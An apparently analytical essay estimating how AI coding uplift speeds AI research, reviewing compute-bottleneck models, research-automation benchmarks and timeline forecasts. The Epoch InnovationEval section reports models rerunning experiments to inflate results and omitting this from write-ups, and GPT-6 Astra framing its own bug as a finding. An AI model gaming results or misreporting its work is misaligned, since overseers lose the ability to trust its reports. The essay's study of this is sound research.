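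METR's November assessment provides a rougher check. The AI Futures Project converted it into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7 under Greenblatt's central assumptions. That is a plausible increase from Kwa's figure of 2.5 for the spring. With an exponent of a third, the same speedup would require an uplift of nearly nine, not far from the 12 that people at Anthropic informally report. The assessment is therefore consistent with either a moderate uplift, if labour strongly affects the pace of research, or a very large one, if labour affects it less.

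Computing power is growing too, and people inside a lab may find it hard to separate its effect from that of AI labour. Kwa points out that if a lab's computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, its research would go about five times as fast, but AI labour alone would only have doubled the speed.

### Whether computing power holds research back

Fixed exponents imply that a given percentage increase in labour speeds research up by the same proportion however much labour a lab already has. According to the compute bottleneck argument, this is wrong because researchers still have to test their ideas on chips. If labour and computing power are complements, with a σ below 1, each further percentage increase in labour achieves less, and even unlimited labour speeds research up only by a fixed factor. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software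 Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a version of the argument from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch takes a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and considers even that low enough to make an acceleration driven by software alone fizzle out.

The table below compares this value with Cobb–Douglas, using Greenblatt's 0.55 as the starting weight on labour and holding computing power constant.

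| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic research speedup if σ is 1 | If σ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 |

The choice hardly matters for gains of the size that Kwa estimates, but it matters more than anything else for the gains that full automation might bring. Lab staff could therefore be right about how much faster their research has become and still be badly wrong about what happens when AI does all of it, because nothing they have experienced so far would have shown them which column applies to them.

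In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the usual computing power but fewer and slower researchers. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The thought experiment shows that labour matters, but losing labour can hurt a lab much more than extra labour helps it. If σ is 0.7, making researchers ten times slower cuts the pace of research by a factor of 4.6, while making them ten times faster raises it by a factor of only 2.7.

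Evidence from factories may also not apply to AI labs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the labs' own behaviour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If labs buy far more computing power per employee when its price falls, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, high enough that computing power would not be a bottleneck.

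They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive even as chips have become cheaper, because the models have grown so much. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

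Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and their data could not show which one is. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, and had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly off.

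Work from 2026 has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones and may get better at it. The paper's co-authors include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark, so two of the insiders who have publicly made the case for automated research have also signed a paper that treats this part of it as unsettled.

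Agents also use computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI's decision to devote more of its computing to agents is evidence that they are valuable. But the chips that run them are not available for experiments, so the assumption of constant computing power becomes less accurate as a lab relies more on agents.

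Bottlenecks can also arise within the research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, and distinguishes AI that supplies more research per chip from AI that can do tasks only humans could do before. The tasks that still require people eventually limit gains of the first kind. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in algorithms. If AI improves only the parts of a system that are easy to test, the other parts will come to determine its cost. Some of the easy parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress may therefore speed up only temporarily, and from inside a lab the start of a temporary speedup would look much like the start of a lasting one.

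Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to accelerating its own development without additional people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point. If it rose 2.5-fold, Kwa's figure, the gain was about 6%. Both are below 15%, and the economists think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They stress, however, that the gain per point is probably rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure.

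### How much of a coding gain survives

The table below follows the eightfold rise in code through each step, using Greenblatt's central assumptions for the last two rows.

| Stage | All new code counts fully | Kwa's central estimate | Rush's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Algorithmic research | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

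A 700% increase in code raises the pace of progress by 20–50%. That speedup is large for an industry that was already moving fast, but anyone who judges progress by the amount of code will greatly overestimate it.

Three uncertainties affect the estimate of the current speedup about equally. The final figure in the first column ranges from 1.3 to 1.8 as the share of time that researchers used to spend coding varies from 30% to 70%, and from 1.2 to 1.7 as the exponent on labour varies from 0.3 to 0.7. Accounting for Rush's doubts about the code lowers the figure to 1.2. Forecasts of what happens as automation spreads depend most on how well labour can substitute for computing power, for which published estimates range from about zero to 2.58.

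The best test of this would be for labs to give research teams different amounts of staff and computing power at random, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to do as Cunningham and colleagues suggest and ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. The answers would still be opinions, but managers allocate these scarce resources every week, so they probably understand their effects better than they know how long last month's code would have taken to write by hand.

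## Tests of AI on research work

Economic models estimate how much faster people work when AI helps them. A forecast of full automation also depends on AI's coding skill carrying over to the rest of research. It may not, because programs are much quicker and cheaper to check than research ideas. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

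### Why checkable work comes first

Greenblatt made the argument in detail in spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). Greenblatt focuses on software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. One example is writing a replacement for an existing program, because an agent can compare the two programs' outputs. The agent writes a large set of tests, works until its program passes them, then adds more tests and repeats the process. It still makes bad decisions, but it can usually notice and correct them.

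Easy checking helps at two stages. During training, a company can automatically reward the model for correct solutions. When the model is later used, it can check its own progress and keep going. On some tasks, the company can check solutions during training, but the model can't check its own work. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more when the model can't check its own work than it drops further when the company can't check solutions either.

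In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that agents could complete about half the tasks in this category even when the work would take a person between a month and several years. The tasks they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter. The 50% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, whereas Greenblatt had expected it to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. Agents could therefore handle tasks perhaps 40 to 60 times longer in the favourable category than in a lab's ordinary work, so judging them by their most spectacular projects will greatly overestimate what they can do on other work.

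Greenblatt also ran agents on both software and AI research with the same setup. On two huge software projects, they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On an AI research task, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small tweaks. This was only one research task, and it was hard because people had already optimised what the agents had to improve. The results still led Greenblatt to expect automated research sooner, partly because the agents had done much better on software than expected.

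### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original program is and do not apply to real training runs. The task is also about as easy to check as research gets, because the model only has to time the program and run the checks.

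The choice of next step in an open-ended investigation is much harder to check. To test models on this, Anthropic looked at its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. In a typical session, the researcher might be trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step over the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

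The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because a choice that is known to have gone badly is easy to improve on. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision were like one of these two groups, the researchers' choices would have to go badly about two-thirds of the time for the model to beat them on half of all decisions, which is hard to believe.

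The 20% figure suggests that the judge was not simply favouring other copies of Claude. The rise from 51% to 64% is also informative, because both models faced the same moments. But the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led and could only guess where the model's would have led, because nobody carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked.

In another test, Anthropic let Claude agents run a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much the supervision closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

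The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, so they did far more than programming. They also worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming a normal working week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as often happens with methods tuned to a score on a small system.

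*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better transfer. Agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten known faults out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the agents' results.

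The researchers had at most eight hours, which is little time to develop a training method, and they were competing with the agents' best work. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure. They contrast these with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people may not notice that a solution is wrong.

### TasteVal

Coding skill helps an agent in most of these tests, so a good score does not prove that the agent chose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to remove that advantage by giving every model the same coding agent. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, which they keep secret so that solutions can't end up in training data. They published a similar task, not used in the benchmark, in which the researcher picks about a tenth of a large collection of unfiltered web text in nine languages and the coding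 agent trains a small model on the selection. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. Both models and experts had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

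Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly from task to task. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

In the spring, Greenblatt wrote that AI able to use expensive resources more efficiently than top experts seemed at least several years away. Within months, a model had overtaken a group of experts on a small-scale version of that skill. The experiments ran on a single chip, so they were too cheap to disprove Greenblatt's forecast.

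Progress on *TasteVal* has accelerated while coding has improved. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. It has also grown faster relative to their general ability. Each doubling now takes a gain of 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 15.7 before.

The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can be true because a model may match the expert's final score within a few hours and then improve on it only slightly. Such a model saves a lot of computing time but does not necessarily produce a much better method.

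Every task also came with a clear score, which usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the score, so we don't know how much less efficient people would have been without it. But researchers at the frontier usually have to devise their own measure of progress, which makes the lower figure more relevant to them.

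The models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. It found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known parts well may be the best strategy. The benchmark therefore can't show whether people are better than models at inventing things.

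Agents tend to get stuck on their early ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that considerable extra computing did not close the gap. A simple remedy was to stop the agent periodically, start several copies that kept its files but not its conversation, and continue with the copy that did best. This scored 66% higher than a single run with the same amount of computing. If a simple remedy helps that much, getting stuck may not remain a serious obstacle for long.

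### Epoch AI's tests

Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

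A programmer who made the same mistake with the limit would probably get an error message. Here the experiment ran to the end and produced numbers, so only someone who wondered why so many answers were missing would have caught the problem.

Models failed every task partly because of how Epoch builds the test. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once AI has mastered them will tend to show AI failing at the rest. Work that falls short of the test's strict standard may still save a person a lot of time. But Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, since the remaining points may be the hardest.

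AI models can beat experts on *TasteVal* and still fail Epoch's test because the tasks differ. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a number to improve and measured how fast they improved it. Epoch required finished work that an employer could accept, which meant the models also had to decide what would make the work good.

Another of Epoch's tests, InnovationEval, is closer to what an AI lab does. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of that technique's gains on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that.

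Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better, and their notes show they knew what this would do. Fable 5's notes describe its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. A lab using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would reduce the time they saved.

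The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded. Many capable researchers could spend 3,000 hours of chip time on the same problem and find nothing. It would be fairer to give several human teams the same amount of chip time without showing them the paper. But lack of ideas was only part of the models' problem. Newer models also had trouble making a good idea work when each attempt used a lot of chip time and the results were noisy. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding its technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the technique, but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

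### Mathematics

The results in mathematics are the best evidence that AI is good at more than programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. Professional mathematicians had failed to solve those open problems, so the solutions can't have been on the internet. AI can therefore come up with new ideas, at least in mathematics.

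Skill at mathematics is not just a by-product of skill at coding either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but it shows that the best model for one kind of work need not be the best for another, so a lab's experience of automated coding is an imperfect guide even to a related field.

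Answers in mathematics, as in code, are easy to check. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a computer can compare with the model's, and a program can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the task resembled Greenblatt's huge software tasks in that it required an enormous amount of work but few new ideas, and every stage could be reliably checked. Solving an open problem also requires new ideas, but the model can still discard a failed attempt with little loss.

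Greenblatt treats ease of checking and the need for new ideas as separate properties of a task. The mathematics results show that AI has become much better at tasks that need new ideas and are easy to check, but they provide little evidence about tasks where checking is slow, expensive or unreliable. A model can try thousands of arguments for what one large training run costs. Resubmitting a faulty proof also doesn't change a proof checker's result, whereas the agents in InnovationEval could rerun a bad method until it got a good score.

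This may explain why AI has solved open problems in mathematics but could not match one good paper on training methods. If so, advances in mathematics are good evidence that AI will get better at the theoretical parts of AI research and at algorithms that a computer can test exactly, but weaker evidence that it will learn to choose which large experiments to run.

### Which parts of research the skill now covers

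AI agents' coding skill has already carried over to a substantial part of AI research. Agents can implement an experiment from a precise description, make code faster and build internal tools. They can also test ways of prompting a model or connecting it to software, as long as there is a good benchmark that is cheap to run. By spring 2026, Redwood Research counted all of this as easy-to-verify work, though Greenblatt stressed that it was only a modest part of what AI companies did. *TasteVal* and the automated safety projects extend this range to small training experiments with a clear score, including choosing which experiment to run next.

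It is less clear how well agents can prepare training data or build the practice tasks that models learn from. Agents can produce both quickly, but the quality of the results is hard to judge until a model has trained on them. Agents' work on large training runs is even harder to assess, because testing whether a change speeds up such a run without damaging the model is expensive. None of the tests discussed here measured how well AI judges whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large run.

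The evidence is weakest for choosing problems. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, as did the people who set the automated safety projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing strategic taste by having models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would get 50% right, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would get 77%. With so few pairs, the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

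A model might learn this kind of judgement by training on records of people's decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven frontier models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management, but that models trained on journals' publication decisions did much better. Such a model learns what editors accept, which may differ from what is true or useful. AI labs have better records to train on, since they know the results of many of their own past experiments.

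This training may not carry over from one field to another. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators was unsure how well improvement on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would generalise to others, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

All these tests leave out much of a researcher's job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, and warns forecasters against extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. It gives the example of coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. AI may be better at such work than anyone has shown, because a task that is hard for an agent to check is also hard for an evaluator to grade. But people who say AI will soon do all of a lab's research are relying on their own impressions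 of how well it does these tasks, and those are the impressions that are hardest to check.

Greenblatt agrees with Anthropic that AI without excellent research taste could still greatly speed up a lab if people supply ideas and some judgement. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which fits that description better than it fits a lab that is close to running without people.

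## How coding evidence enters timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses evidence about coding to forecast the date of the Automated Coder milestone with its public tool, the AI Futures Model. At the start of 2026, the main evidence was METR's time horizons. In August the group gave most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs, and in November to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

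### Extrapolating time horizons

The first version of the method uses effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. The forecasters estimate how quickly time horizons lengthen as effective compute grows. They then guess the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, find the effective compute at which the trend reaches it, and project when a lab will have that level of effective compute.

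In April 2026 the AI Futures Project used this method and moved its forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and new models continued the fast recent trend, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

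Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder forward by about six months. Being impressed by one coding model can therefore change a person's forecast even if they work outside the labs.

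The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are almost 15 months of progress apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. The best models also complete so many of the tasks that the test barely distinguishes between them. The trend is less uncertain because it draws on many models, but forecasters rely on the newest ones to judge whether progress has sped up.

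Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in January METR increased the number of tasks in its test that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The tasks are mostly easy-to-check software work, which suits AI better than much of what a lab does. Correcting for this may make the forecast date only four to six months later, if time horizons on a lab's ordinary tasks stay two or three times shorter than on the test, as Greenblatt estimated.

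The choice of trend matters more. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Ten more doublings would take 3.7 years at the 2025 rate and almost six at the long-run rate.

The doubling time may also change. An agent that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes could keep working on a task of any length, so each doubling may be easier than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. The AI Futures Project says people disagree strongly about how much of this speedup to expect, which can lead to vastly different predictions. It also doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to Automated Coder. If none does, the method has a serious flaw, because it needs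 one.

### Extrapolating the speedup

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remaining gain grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, A is the uplift at Automated Coder and T is the doubling time of the gain, then

months until Automated Coder = T × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

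Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026. The table below changes only the present uplift.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
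|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.33 | Kokotajlo's 2, if it is 1.5 times too high | 5.8 | 29 | January 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Going from the lowest figure to the highest moves the date by 31 months. The date in the third row is 8 months earlier than in the second, so an error as large as the one METR found among developers in 2025 would matter but would not turn a two-year forecast into a ten-year one. Errors shift the date most when the uplift is small, and if AI currently gives no speedup, the formula gives no date.

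The 1.04 figure comes from the new recruits in METR's second developer trial. They were not lab staff and used older models, so 44 months is an extreme case. Kokotajlo also took into account the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. His figure of 2 already discounts the staff's answers heavily.

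The uplift needed for Automated Coder matters much less. The full AI Futures Model puts it at 32 in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked why any particular speedup should make a lab willing to fire its programmers. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and could not do the rest, the uplift would be 20 by Amdahl's law. A lab would still lose more by firing its engineers, which would leave it with no output, than by giving up AI, which would return it to its old output. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which may well be right but is not shown by a trend in uplift.

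### When a constant bias cancels out

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the bias has been "significantly increasing over time". Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the reported gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings.

The reply is correct if reported gains are a fixed multiple of true gains. Let G be the true gain and R the reported gain, with R = bG. If b is the same in both surveys, then

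R₂ / R₁ = bG₂ / bG₁ = G₂ / G₁

and the doubling time is right however large b is. The present uplift will still be wrong, though, and anyone who uses it will get a date that is too early by T × log₂(b). If staff report three times their true gain and the doubling time is five months, the date is eight months too early. The defence therefore covers one of the two numbers that a survey supplies. Kokotajlo dealt with the other by lowering the staff's 4 to 2, which was a matter of judgement.

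If the bias b rises between the surveys, it accounts for part of the apparent growth. If b had doubled, the true gain would have risen only sixfold, and the true doubling time would be almost 40% longer than the reported one. The bias could rise as people forget how long work took by hand.

The algebra also changes if people misjudge their total speed instead of the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did. If reported uplift is always k times true uplift, then

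R = kG + (k − 1)

The extra term k − 1 stays the same size while the gain grows, so it inflates early reported gains proportionally more than later ones. With k at 1.2, reports of 1.25 and 4 correspond to true uplifts of 1.04 and 3.3, so the true gain grew 56-fold while the reported gain grew twelvefold. In this case, the staff's bias makes the present uplift look too high and its growth look too slow. These errors shift the forecast in opposite directions. With k at 1.5, as in METR's trial, the first report would mean that AI was slowing people down, so the gain would start below zero and have no doubling time.

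The two survey figures are also not comparable, because both the sample and the kind of average changed between them. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that 1.25 was the median answer about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. It describes the 4 as a geometric mean and takes it from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April.

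In a larger Anthropic survey in August 2025, staff reported an average productivity gain of 50%. The heavy users surveyed soon afterwards reported half that, although they had a newer model and heavy users would normally be expected to report more. The tools had not become worse, so the gap most likely comes from differences in the questions or samples.

The figure of 4 may not measure coding uplift either. Anthropic called it a productivity uplift, and Redwood Research found the company's meaning unclear. If the staff were describing all their work, their uplift on coding alone was probably higher than 4, which would mean Automated Coder is nearer.

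Taken at face value, the survey figures give a doubling time of about two months. Mythos Preview was further ahead than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, so the forecasters in effect spread the same rise over roughly a year, the time the company would normally have needed to make that much progress. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had a sense that growth was slower.

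Starting from the August survey's 1.5 instead of 1.25 would have given nearly the same result. The gain would rise sixfold, with a doubling time of about 4.8 months over the same adjusted period. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore reasonable, but the surveys alone are not enough to tell whether the doubling time is 3.5 months or 5. With his other inputs, shortening it from 5 months to 3.5 moves Automated Coder from May 2028 to November 2027.

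### Inputs that do not come from coding

The August update also added a method based on the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters fit an exponential curve to revenue as AI capabilities improve, then guess how much revenue a company will have when it reaches Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and use a median current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the guess would move the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

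Revenue does not depend on what lab employees think of their own productivity, but some of it comes from coding tools. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, when Anthropic's total was in the $10 billion range. Customers can also overestimate how much a coding tool helps them and pay for it on that basis.

Industry totals can also mislead because the mix of companies changes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another of the same initial size grows tenfold, their combined revenue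 grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

The forecasters also compare events with their own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. These predictions include revenue and computing power as well as AI's abilities. Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Uplift lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

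Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs before working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than three independent measurements, because he chose the inputs for all three estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

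The full model, in which the doubling time shortens as automation spreads, gave earlier dates than the simple formula. The forecasters looked at the same coding evidence, but their final medians for Automated Coder were more than two years apart. Kokotajlo chose November 2027, Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, chose January 2029, and Lifland chose January 2030. Lifland pushed his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought AI models' poor judgement and unreliable behaviour might limit their usefulness even as their technical skill grew.

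Research taste played only a minor part in August. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste would improve, but this affected his forecast of what would follow Automated Coder more than his forecast of when Automated Coder would arrive.

### Greenblatt's revision

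In spring 2026 Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a little under 30%. Much of the evidence was agents' success on huge software projects, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. New coding models had also beaten Greenblatt's expectations several times in a row. Greenblatt also expected labs to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and thought better software for organising agents would get more out of existing models.

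Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research also lists evidence against the change, including that taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. This may be because taste comes mainly from pretraining, a model's initial training on large amounts of data, where progress is perhaps two or three times slower than in AI overall. Greenblatt warned that the new probabilities might change on further reflection.

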